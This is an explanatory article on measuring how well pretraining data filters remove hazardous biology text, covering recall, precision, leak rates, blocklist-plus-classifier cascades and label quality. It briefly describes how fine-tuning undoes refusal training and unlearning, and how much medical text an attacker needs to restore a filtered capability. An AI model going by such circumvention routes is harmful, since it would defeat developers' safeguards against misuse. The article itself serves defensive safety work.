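# Auditing pretraining data filters: how much hazardous text gets through, and how much a model can learn from it

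## What it means for a pretraining filter to have worked

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The text comes from the pretraining corpus, a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and forum threads, that developers gather mostly from the web. Training software splits each document into tokens, short strings that are usually a word or part of one, and the model learns to predict them one after another. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained fairly small models on about 500 billion tokens from 410 million documents, or some 1,200 tokens per document. Many developers then add an annealing stage, also called midtraining, a shorter phase on higher-quality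 and more specialised text. In *Deep Ignorance*, this stage used 50 billion tokens, half of them from fresh web pages and about 30 per cent from academic and encyclopedic writing.

Some of this text concerns dangerous subjects, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. A developer could train on all of it and afterwards teach the model to refuse questions, or apply "unlearning", extra training meant to erase a subject. But other people can reverse these measures by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the pretrained model has it, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start from the observation that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning. The problem is worst for open-weight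 models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Developers filter the text before training to try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. If they discover a gap in the filter after training, however, they have to train again from the start or fall back on the weaker methods.

### Counting what a filter catches and misses

The developer first writes a definition of the text it wants to remove. Documents that meet this definition are hazardous. In the common design, a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text) scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this design at the AI developer Anthropic. The removed documents are called flagged documents,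 and the rest form the retained corpus, on which the model trains. Hazardous documents in the retained corpus are called leaked documents.

To find out how well the filter does, somebody needs a test set of documents with trusted labels, the ground truth, which come from human experts or from a stronger model. Suppose a test set has 10,000 documents, half of them hazardous, and the filter sorts them like this:

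| | Flagged | Retained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,850 | 5,150 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags (4,750 of 5,000, or 95 per cent). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags (100 of 5,000, or 2 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous (4,750 of 4,850, or 98 per cent). The leak rate is the share of the retained corpus that is hazardous (250 of 5,150, or 4.9 per cent). Prevalence is the share of the whole set that is hazardous (here 50 per cent). A lower threshold flags more documents of both kinds, which raises recall and the false-positive rate and usually lowers precision.

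Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so adding a million harmless documents would not change recall. Precision and the leak rate come from columns, which mix the two rows, so both depend heavily on how common hazardous text is. It is usually much more common in a test set than on the web, because a test set with only a few hazardous documents would be useless. O'Brien and colleagues tested their bioweapons filters on 30,330 documents, of which 10,809, about 36 per cent, were positive examples.

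Now suppose the developer runs the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, over a million documents with a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. The filter flags 950 of the 1,000 hazardous documents and 19,980 (2 per cent) of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 20,930 flagged documents, only 950 are hazardous. Precision has dropped from 98 per cent to 4.5 per cent because hazardous documents are rarer.

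With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This filter's precision is 84 per cent at a prevalence of 10 per cent and 32 per cent at a prevalence of 1 per cent. Below a prevalence of about 2 per cent, most of what it removes is harmless. Restoring precision to 98 per cent at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent would require a false-positive rate a thousand times lower, about one harmless document in 50,000.

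A filter with low precision makes the model less useful by discarding good text, though a developer with text to spare may accept that. Precision, whether low or high, doesn't show how much hazardous text got through. Reading a sample of the flagged documents is the easiest way to check a filter, but it measures only precision, because the hazardous documents that the filter missed are among those it didn't flag.

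The leak rate can also mislead, because hazardous documents are rare even before filtering. In the million-document example, 50 hazardous documents leak into a retained corpus of 979,070, or about one in 20,000. A developer could truthfully announce that the retained corpus is 99.995 per cent clean, but the corpus was already 99.9 per cent clean before filtering.

The calculation simplifies by assuming that the false-positive rate is the same in the corpus as in the test set. Harmless documents in a test set tend to be hard cases, such as general biology papers, whereas most harmless web pages are on subjects like football or recipes and are easy to classify. The false-positive rate over a whole corpus is therefore probably lower than the test suggests, and precision higher. Recall can also differ between the test set and the corpus, but there the test is more likely to overstate the share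 of hazardous text the filter catches.

### Evidence about the data and evidence about the model

All of these figures are process evidence, which describes what the developers did to the corpus and how well they did it. Outcome evidence describes which questions the trained model can answer, which tasks it can carry out, and how much fine-tuning it takes to change those abilities.

Software safety engineers have argued about the same division. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, separate process assurance, which is confidence in the rigour of the work, from product assurance, which is confidence in how the software behaves. They explain that industry standards came to rely on process because testing cannot confirm the failure rates required of the most critical software. Statistical testing before release can generally show that a program fails no more than about once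 in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, while the most critical aircraft software must fail no more than once in a billion flying hours. The standards therefore prescribe a way of working and accept compliance in place of a measured failure rate. Habli and colleagues object that good methods do not necessarily produce a good product, and that an explicit argument is missing for why the results of the process should give confidence in the product.

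The claim at stake is what AI safety researchers usually call an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with every restriction removed. The standard version, in *Safety Cases* (2024), rests on outcome evidence. A red team, whose members act as attackers, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and designs simpler proxy tasks that anyone following such a plan would have to be able to do. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those tasks, and it still fails. This is convincing only if the red team is about as inventive as the real attackers and fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and both conditions are hard to establish.

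How a model was built can also be evidence that it lacks a capability. A footnote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model whose architecture and training data are enough to conclude, without testing, that it cannot process audio. An argument from filtering is similar but much weaker, because GPT-2 was trained on no audio at all, while a filtered corpus still contains some hazardous text. Someone has to measure how much.

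Showing that a filter worked takes both tests of the model and a record of what the developer removed. A model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it is too small or because the testers prompted it badly, and the record helps to distinguish those cases from a real lack of knowledge. But the record can't show what a model has pieced together from permitted text. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for basing a safety claim about a different capability almost entirely on behavioural tests, where traditional safety engineering would combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, process assurance and independent assessment.

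### The argument from process

Habli and colleagues ask for the missing step in writing. For a pretraining filter it needs five premises:

1. The labels capture the hazard.
2. The filter has high recall on the labelled test set.
3. That recall carries over to the whole corpus.
4. The filter ran on everything the model saw.
5. The amount of leaked text that this recall implies, together with the text the filter rightly kept, is too little to teach the capability.

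If all five are true, the model lacks the capability. The first four give an estimate of how much hazardous text remained, and the fifth is needed to draw a conclusion about the model from that estimate. Any one of them can be false while the other four are true.

Labelling text as hazardous takes judgement, because the same facts about a virus are useful to both vaccine makers and weapon makers. If experts mark papers on engineered pathogens as hazardous but not laboratory protocols that a weapon maker would need just as much, a filter trained on their labels can score very well against those labels and still leave the protocols in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues use an existing public test, WMDP-Bio, as their target, and say openly that they don't try to decide for themselves what counts as hazardous. The test's multiple-choice biology questions stand in for knowledge useful to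 a bioweapon maker.

Recall on the test set can mislead, even though it is measured directly and so looks like the safest of the five. If the set holds only 100 hazardous documents and the filter flags 95, the true recall could plausibly be between about 89 and 98 per cent, which means the filter could be missing about 2 to 11 per cent of hazardous documents. A developer might also report recall at one threshold, then find that the filter removes too much harmless text and run it at a higher one.

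How well measured recall carries over to the corpus depends on how closely the test documents resemble the hazardous documents in it. O'Brien and colleagues used expert labels that cover scientific papers almost exclusively. They warn that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and they had a language model rewrite papers into such forms to widen the range. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents and scored their classifiers on text written by language models, which they acknowledge may differ from real pretraining documents. Inspecting the 950 hazardous documents flagged in the million-document example would not reveal that recall was lower than measured. At 95 per cent recall, 50 others leaked, but if recall on real web text were 70 per cent, the 950 would be part of about 1,357, and about 407 would have leaked.

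Gaps in coverage are perhaps the easiest failure to overlook. A developer might filter the main corpus but forget the text that replaces what the filter removed, or the examples for later fine-tuning. A classifier that reads only the opening pages of a long document leaves the rest unchecked. The annealing stage needs particular care because its text is rich in scientific writing. If, for illustration, 0.1 per cent of documents in the main corpus and 1 per cent in the annealing text were hazardous, then with the corpus sizes from O'Brien and colleagues, a filter with 95 per cent recall would miss about 20,500 hazardous documents in the main corpus and about 44,500 in the annealing text, although the annealing text has a tenth of the tokens. Without a filter at the annealing stage, the model would train on all 890,000 hazardous documents there. A pretraining filter also doesn't cover text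 that reaches the model after training, for instance through a search tool.

Recall figures don't show whether the hazardous text that gets through is enough for a model to learn from. The 20,500 documents in the illustration would come to about 25 million tokens at average length, which is 0.005 per cent of the corpus but also about as much text as 200 full-length books. Whether that is enough depends on how models learn. The retained corpus also contains ordinary biology, chemistry and laboratory technique, which nobody wants to remove and which a dangerous capability also draws on. Glarou and Jaggi write that even refined data selection methods only estimate which documents contribute to learning a subject, and remain a proxy for what the finished model will learn from the text it sees. Perfect recall, measured on every document with faultless labels, would therefore still not establish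 what a model could learn from the retained text.

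## Keyword lists, learned classifiers and two-stage filters

A filter has to classify every document in the corpus, so with hundreds of millions of documents, the cost per document largely determines which methods a developer can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks and safeguards, lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset as the difficulties of filtering at this scale. Methods range from plain text search to asking a large language model about each document, and their costs per document differ by a factor of many thousands.

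### How each kind of filter decides

The filters that take the least compute match terms. Software searches a document for the entries on a blocklist and acts if it finds enough of them. It ignores context, so "plague" counts the same in a novel as in a bacteriology paper. O'Brien and colleagues count the terms and act when a document contains two. Chen and colleagues compiled a list of names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and scored each document by the density of those names. Counting makes the filter more likely to act on long documents, while density lets through a long document with one dangerous page.

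FastText, an open-source text classifier, learns from labelled examples which words matter. It assigns a vector, a short list of numbers, to each word and, in the version Chen and colleagues trained, to each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these vectors across the document and turns the average into a score. Researchers call such classifiers "bag-of-words" models because averaging ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

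A fine-tuned small language model can use the surrounding words to distinguish the medical sense of "virus" from the computer security sense, an example from Rathi and Radford. To build such a classifier, the developer takes a model pretrained on general text, adds a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and continues training on documents labelled hazardous or harmless.

A developer can prompt a large model to filter documents instead of training a classifier. The prompt defines hazardous text in written rules, which Chen and colleagues call a constitution, and the model answers whether a document breaks them. This needs no labelled documents, and the developer can change the definition by editing the rules. But the filter works only as well as the rules are worded, and a very large model has to process every document.

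Chen and colleagues also scored documents by loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They made a "canary" model specialised in hazardous material, either by fine-tuning an ordinary model on harmful documents or by putting such documents into the prompt of a model trained not to refuse. A document counts as harmful if the canary predicts it much better than an ordinary model does. The comparison is needed because any model predicts boilerplate such as cookie notices well, so a low loss alone would flag that too. The drawback is that two models must process each document.

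Chen and colleagues rank their methods by how much compute they use. String matching uses the least. FastText uses orders of magnitude less than their fine-tuned classifier, which is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time. The prompted and loss-based methods ran on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which required too much compute to use on the whole corpus.

In other filtering tasks, simple filters ran much faster than language models. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which filtered Turkish web text for quality, fastText processed about 8,880 documents a second and a fine-tuned BERT, an older small language model, processed about 96.5. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that matching 48 patterns took 0.2 milliseconds per text, while a fine-tuned local model took 4.4 seconds and prompted commercial models took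 roughly 6 to 24 seconds. The patterns were 52.7 per cent accurate, the fine-tuned model 95.0 per cent and the commercial models 75 to 80 per cent, although the researchers were testing their own fine-tuned model.

O'Brien and colleagues put training at about 8.3 arithmetic operations per weight per token, and classifying, which needs only a single pass through a model, at about 2. On those figures, scoring every document with a 395-million-weight classifier would add about 1.4 per cent to the computation needed to train their 6.9-billion-weight model. An 8-billion-weight classifier would add about 28 per cent. The percentage falls as the trained model grows, because training takes more computation per token while classifying takes the same amount.

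### A blocklist followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues combined term matching with a fine-tuned classifier. To build the blocklist, they used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to list scientific terms from each of 15,231 papers that would be rare elsewhere. These papers were the training portion of a set of 24,453 selected by the experts behind WMDP-Bio. The researchers instructed the model to leave out words that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". In a second round, they used it to assess whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They then counted each term's occurrences in the expert-selected papers and in general biology papers, and kept the term only if at least 40 per cent of them were in the expert-selected papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

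With a 40 per cent cut-off, the list includes some fairly ordinary vocabulary. A published random sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that biology students use to copy DNA. A course handout that mentioned any two of these would meet the rule.

Documents with fewer than two terms go straight into the retained corpus. They make up 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents and 90.64 per cent of the annealing documents. A one-stage filter removes the rest, about 34.5 million pretraining documents and 8.3 million annealing documents. A two-stage filter instead sends them to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents.

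ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This lets the filter catch hazardous passages deep inside a long text, but it also makes long harmless documents more likely to be removed. If each harmless chunk had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless book of 15 chunks would have a 14 per cent chance of being removed.

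The researchers trained models on several versions of the filter, three of which removed these shares of documents:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong": blocklist alone in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| "Weak": blocklist alone in pretraining, blocklist plus classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| "Extra weak": blocklist plus classifier in both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

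The names can mislead, since the "weak" filter treated the pretraining corpus exactly as the "strong" one did.

For the 4.96 per cent version, O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold unusually low, at 0.0105. The common default is 0.5, where the classifier rates "hazardous" and "harmless" as equally likely. At 0.0105, the filter removes any document that the classifier gives at least about a 1 in 95 chance of being hazardous. The researchers say they did little tuning, and they describe the threshold by the share of annealing documents it removed, about 5 per cent, not by a target for recall. Raising it to 0.5 puts about 2.6 million documents back into the annealing text, so readers learn very little from a statement that a developer "used a ModernBERT filter" unless it also gives the threshold.

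In a two-stage filter, the classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that happen to contain blocklisted terms. For scientific papers and general web pages, its decisions mostly matched the blocklist's. They differed on pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where O'Brien and colleagues judged most of the removed documents to be harmless. Even with the classifier, the filter removed non-technical articles about the economic and social effects of COVID-19.

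O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a two-stage filter applied in both training stages uses compute equal to 0.83 per cent of that used to train the model, or 0.61 per cent if only the annealing text goes through the classifier. Llama models used about two-thirds of the 0.83 per cent before any filtering began, mainly to rewrite papers into other formats for training the classifier. Running the classifier on the documents the blocklist escalated took about 0.25 per cent of training compute. Scoring every document would have taken roughly 1.4 per cent, so the blocklist saved a little over 1 per cent.

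These percentages are based on arithmetic operations, and filtering compares less favourably with training in chip time. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18 per cent of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours it took to train one model. The chips were presumably idle for much of the run, waiting for slower parts of the system, so the true saving from the blocklist could be much larger than 1 per cent, depending on how busy the engineers can keep the chips.

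### Why the classifier can't make up for the blocklist

The saving has a price in recall. Suppose the corpus contains *h* hazardous documents. The blocklist escalates a share *r*₁ of them, and the classifier flags a share *r*₂ of the hazardous documents it receives. The filter removes only documents that both the blocklist and the classifier flag, so it removes *h* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ of the hazardous ones. Dividing by *h* gives

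recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Since *r*₂ can't be more than 1, the recall of the whole filter can't be higher than that of the blocklist. The classifier never runs on documents that the blocklist didn't flag.

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a blocklist escalates 84,200 documents to a classifier, about the same share as in *Deep Ignorance*. The escalated documents include 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, close to the rate measured on that paper's test set. The classifier then flags 90 per cent of the hazardous documents it receives and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

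| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the blocklist | 20 | 915,780 | 915,800 |
| Escalated, then approved by the classifier | 98 | 79,059 | 79,157 |
| Removed | 882 | 4,161 | 5,043 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter's recall is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2 per cent. The classifier raises precision from about 1 per cent (980 of 84,200) to 17 per cent and keeps nearly 80,000 documents in the corpus that the blocklist alone would have removed, but it also increases the number of leaked documents from 20 to 118. Lowering the classifier's threshold to zero would catch the additional 98, but the filter would then be equivalent to the blocklist alone, and 20 documents would still leak.

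Suppose much of the hazardous text in the real corpus uses plainer words than the papers the blocklist's terms came from, so the blocklist escalates a smaller share of it than it did in the test set. If it escalates only 70 per cent of the hazardous documents, recall falls to 63 per cent. Better labels, a larger classifier or a lower classifier threshold could raise recall to 70 per cent at most. An auditor who examined only the documents the classifier scored would not notice the drop, because the additional misses never reached the classifier.

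A developer has to measure *r*₂ on hazardous documents that the blocklist has escalated. Testing the classifier on all hazardous documents gives a slightly different number. Both stages probably miss some of the same texts, such as those with unusual vocabulary, and if so, multiplying their separate recalls gives a figure that is too low. The error is small when both recalls are high. With separate recalls of 98 and 90 per cent, for example, the filter's true recall must lie between 88 and 90 per cent.

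O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text removed from their annealing data with documents that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had approved, to keep the proportion of scientific writing steady. In the example, about 1 in 800 of those documents is hazardous, compared with about 1 in 46,000 of the documents that the blocklist passed. The replacements therefore come from the pool that contains any hazardous documents the classifier missed.

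Filters can also run side by side, removing a document if either one flags it. A hazardous document then gets through only if both miss it. If a blocklist had 70 per cent recall, a classifier had 90 per cent, and their misses were independent, the combined recall would be 97 per cent. But the classifier would have to score the whole corpus, and the developer would lose every harmless document that either filter flagged.

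### Anthropic's comparison

Chen and colleagues tried both arrangements. They started with six classification methods: a fine-tuned small model, two versions of a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with constitutions that covered different aspects of CBRN weapons, loss scoring, fastText and matching of named entities. (Their post lists these under five headings, and loss scoring came in two variants, so other counts are possible.)

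They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model 0.94. They left out entity matching, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm.

An F1 score is a poor measure of how much hazardous text a filter misses. A filter with 99 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall scores 0.96, and so does one with 93 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall, but the first misses 7 per cent of hazardous documents and the second misses 1 per cent. The test documents were also unusual because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the best-scoring classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. For harmless examples, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For harmful ones, a version trained not to refuse answered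 questions from WMDP, the wider test to which WMDP-Bio belongs.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned small model and built two variants of that filter. One ran entity matching in parallel. The other was a two-step filter that added the prompted Sonnet, which at that price can only have judged a small part of the corpus. They then trained pairs of models from scratch at a range of thresholds, one model on the original text and one on filtered text. The filtered text came from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

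The two-step filter had the best F1 scores but did worst at lowering the model's score on hazardous questions. The model scored slightly higher with this filter than with no filtering, while the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score. Adding the entity list made no consistent difference, perhaps, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

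The two-stage design explains part of this. At any given threshold for the small model, a second check can only return documents to the corpus, so recall falls unless the check is very accurate. That can account for a weaker effect, but not for a rise above the unfiltered model, which may just be noise. To explain the poor result, Chen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lead on synthetic documents may not have carried over to real ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn to recognise it from labelled examples.

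Other projects have had similar problems. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026), the best classifier scored above 0.95 on every measure in testing, but a smaller share of its flags was correct when researchers checked them in a large web corpus. Because sensitive personal information is rare in such a corpus, that share would fall even if the false-positive rate stayed the same, so the drop is weaker evidence of a shift between synthetic and real text than it first appears. *SkillScreen* (2026), which screens add-on instructions for AI agents for malicious content, is more relevant to prompting. To catch 95.6 per cent of the malicious items in one test set, the paper's own screening model wrongly flagged 24 to 33 per cent of the harmless ones, and a fine-tuned ModernBERT wrongly flagged 35 to 76 per cent. GPT-5.5, a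 much larger model working from a prompt, flagged 78.5 per cent of the harmless items, or 65.7 per cent when the prompt included eight examples.

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, each give or take 0.4. Their headline figure is a 33 per cent reduction. The questions have four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent right, and the researchers counted only the part of the score above that:

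1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The calculation is reasonable, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 25 per cent. By this measure, two-thirds of the above-chance score remained after filtering. Accuracy itself fell by 2.9 percentage points. If a model answers some questions from knowledge and guesses the rest at random, the unfiltered model answered about 11.6 per cent from knowledge and the filtered one about 7.7 per cent. Because the unfiltered model had so little relevant knowledge, the reduction in above-chance score is hard to measure precisely. Shifting the two accuracies by 0.4 percentage points in opposite directions changes it to 25 or 41 per cent, depending on which one rises.

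The harmless tests covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology, and none showed a significant drop at this threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold from a range after seeing the results, which tends to make the results look slightly better than they are. Their threshold of 0.939 can't be compared with the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, because each is a score on a different classifier's scale and can be interpreted only by which documents it removes.

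### Filter designs from 2026

Developers also use two-stage filters to find text they want to keep. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex selected web pages rich in facts. A large language model labeled several hundred thousand documents, and Yandex's engineers trained two classifiers on the labels, one with half a billion weights and one with 8 billion. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents differently. Adding the larger classifier's top-ranked documents to the training text gave the most consistent gains on the engineers' tests, and they concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable material. Anthropic's result looks similar, in that a classification score was a poor guide to what a model would learn from the chosen text.

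Running the larger Yandex classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The engineers instead ran stages that needed less compute first, set them for high recall, and sent only about 5 per cent of the corpus to the 8-billion-weight model. The cascade kept about 95 per cent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute. Losing one useful page in twenty hardly matters to a developer collecting facts, but a filter with the same recall on hazardous documents would let one in twenty through.

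*MoganBert-TR* takes a different approach to reducing the compute its better classifier needs. It uses the slow BERT model to label about 480,000 documents and trains fastText on those labels. The two models agreed on 94.4 per cent of documents that BERT had not seen before. A fast copy like this can score a whole corpus without a blocklist in front of it. For rare hazardous text, agreement would need to be checked separately on the hazardous documents, because two classifiers that both pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time.

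Rathi and Radford instead improved the small classifier. Using medicine as a proxy domain, they pretrained two language models on educational web pages and medical papers, one predicting text forwards and the other backwards. They then fitted a simple classifier to the two models' combined internal signals. The resulting 224-million-weight classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 at labelling individual tokens, against 0.812 for the larger ModernBERT-Large. A version that judged whole documents reached 0.941, measured against labels from Claude Sonnet 4. For most of their experiments they set the threshold where F1 was highest, which treats precision and recall as equally important, but someone mainly worried about leaks would set it lower.

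*SkillScreen* illustrates how much a lower threshold can increase false positives. At the default threshold of 0.5, ModernBERT-Large caught about 96 per cent of malicious items and wrongly flagged 2 to 7 per cent of harmless ones. The researchers then lowered the threshold until the model caught 99 per cent of malicious items on a validation set. On the test set, it caught 98.5 to 99.1 per cent but wrongly flagged 25 to 38 per cent of harmless items. That would be too many false positives for a pretraining corpus if the same trade-off held there, but most web pages are far easier to tell apart from hazardous text than malicious agent instructions are from harmless ones.

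Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents by medical content and removed them from the top down until 20 per cent of the corpus's tokens were gone, rather than using a fixed score as the cutoff. This fixes in advance how much text is removed, but recall then depends on how much hazardous text there is and how good the ranking is. They also used removed text in training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the highest-ranked medical documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model of about a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 17 books.

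All these filters sort text by topic. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, instead estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a trained model's answers. Its developers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent of them from the WMDP set of hazardous papers, and estimated how much each token affected its performance on biosecurity questions. Removing the tokens with the highest estimated influence raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when tokens were removed at random. In principle, this kind of filter could find documents that teach a dangerous capability without looking dangerous, which blocklists and topic classifiers are not built to do. But the test used mostly hazardous text, and in a real corpus the filter would have to find a few such documents among millions.

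## Labelled documents: what precision and recall are measured against

A filter's recall is the share of test documents labelled hazardous that it flags, so this figure depends on who labelled the documents and which documents were chosen.

### Where the labels come from

Experts' labels are the most trusted and the most expensive. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's developers reported that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A developer with less money can have a language model write hazardous documents, which then need no labelling. Chen and colleagues did this, and the filter that scored best on their synthetic documents did worst when they trained models on the filtered text. A developer can also have a strong model label real web pages. This costs little per page, but the quality of the labels depends on the model and its instructions.

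O'Brien and colleagues took their expert labels from two collections of papers that WMDP's makers had assembled from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers on the subjects of WMDP-Bio, including the papers used to write its questions. The "retain" set has 66,360 papers sampled from across biology, excluding those in the forget set and any that matched keywords for the biosecurity topics. The names come from unlearning research. WMDP's makers haven't shared the keywords or said which question came from which paper.

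"Hazardous" therefore means something like "on the subject of WMDP-Bio". A paper that would help someone make a weapon counts the same as a general review of the same topic. WMDP's questions are also deliberately about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

The two sets also leave out papers that contain the keywords but that the experts didn't pick. These papers are probably the hardest for a filter to classify, and a real corpus has many of them, so a test built from the two sets is likely to be easier than filtering a real corpus.

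### How far labellers agree

O'Brien and colleagues don't report how often two experts would have put the same paper in the same set. Other labelling projects are a rough guide to the likely agreement, which seems to depend on how much judgement the label requires.

In *CODA-19* (2020), a physician with a doctorate in genetics and a computer scientist both labelled 129 abstracts of COVID-19 papers, marking which parts gave background, which gave findings, and so on. Nobody had to decide whether anything was dangerous. The two experts' labels still matched only 85 per cent of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for the matches that guessing would produce, using Cohen's kappa:

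kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts had a kappa of 0.788, which implies that about 29 per cent of their labels would have matched by chance alone.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They mostly gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, but disagreed completely in 26 of 336 cases (7.7 per cent). All of these were on questions that call for judgement, such as whether a sample was large enough or whether a paper met particular criteria for causation. When the experts rated papers on a scale, they disagreed completely in 19 of 96 cases (19.8 per cent), most often on the overall score for the evidence.

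Judging whether a document is hazardous is more like giving it an overall score than finding the background section of an abstract. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports how often three annotators agreed when rating dual-use computer security material, meaning material with both legitimate and harmful uses, on an ordered scale. Two annotators chose the same band 52.5 per cent of the time and were within one band of each other 86.8 per cent of the time. Their average kappa was 0.651 with a weighting that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, and 0.521 with a weighting that is less forgiving of small ones.

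These figures may not apply to biology, and they overstate the problem for a filter, which only has to decide whether to remove a document. Two labellers who choose neighbouring bands disagree about removal only if the developer sets the threshold between those bands. But in about 13 per cent of pairs, the ratings were two or more bands apart, and any threshold is likely to fall between the ratings in some of those pairs.

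Disagreement between experts also makes a high score harder to interpret. If a second expert agrees with the first on 85 per cent of documents and a filter agrees with the first on 95 per cent, the filter has probably learned some of the first expert's habits as well as what makes a document hazardous. It might agree with the second expert on no more than 85 per cent.

### What wrong labels do to a recall figure

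Suppose a labeller calls a harmless document hazardous. The filter rightly lets it through, and the test counts a miss. If the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with the labeller's, then

measured recall = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*

where *q* is the share of documents labelled hazardous that really are hazardous, and *r* and *f* are the filter's true recall and false-positive rate. For a filter with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-positive rate, measured recall falls to 85.7 per cent if a tenth of the hazardous labels are wrong. Labellers who overlook hazardous documents do less damage under the same assumption. The hazardous documents they did find are a fair sample of them all, so measured recall stays the same, though measured precision drops because the test counts some correct flags as false positives.

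Random mistakes therefore tend to make a filter look worse than it is, but mistakes that the labeller and the filter share tend to make it look better. Suppose a set has 1,000 hazardous documents, and the labeller marks 200 of them as harmless because they use unusual vocabulary. The filter has trouble with the same vocabulary and flags only 50 of those 200, but it flags 760 of the other 800. Its true recall is 810 out of 1,000, or 81 per cent. Its measured recall is 760 out of 800, or 95 per cent, because the calculation leaves out the 200 mislabelled documents.

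Filters and the labels used to test them are more likely to share mistakes when the same model helps produce both. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to choose candidate terms for the blocklist and to label the web pages used to train and test the filters.

Rathi and Radford started with a token classifier that was right 89 per cent of the time, flipped some of its decisions at random to simulate a worse one, and found that filtering became substantially less effective. Flipping a tenth of the decisions would lower accuracy to about 81 per cent (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1). The 89 per cent is itself uncertain because the ground truth came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into more readable features. The remaining 11 per cent therefore includes the autoencoder's errors as well as the classifier's.

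They also found that a bad classifier could make a good filter if they set its threshold for very high recall and scaled up the model. Token-level classifiers generalised well from low-quality labels, but document-level classifiers did not. This is a reason to worry about label quality for filters like ModernBERT in *Deep Ignorance*, which was trained on document-level labels.

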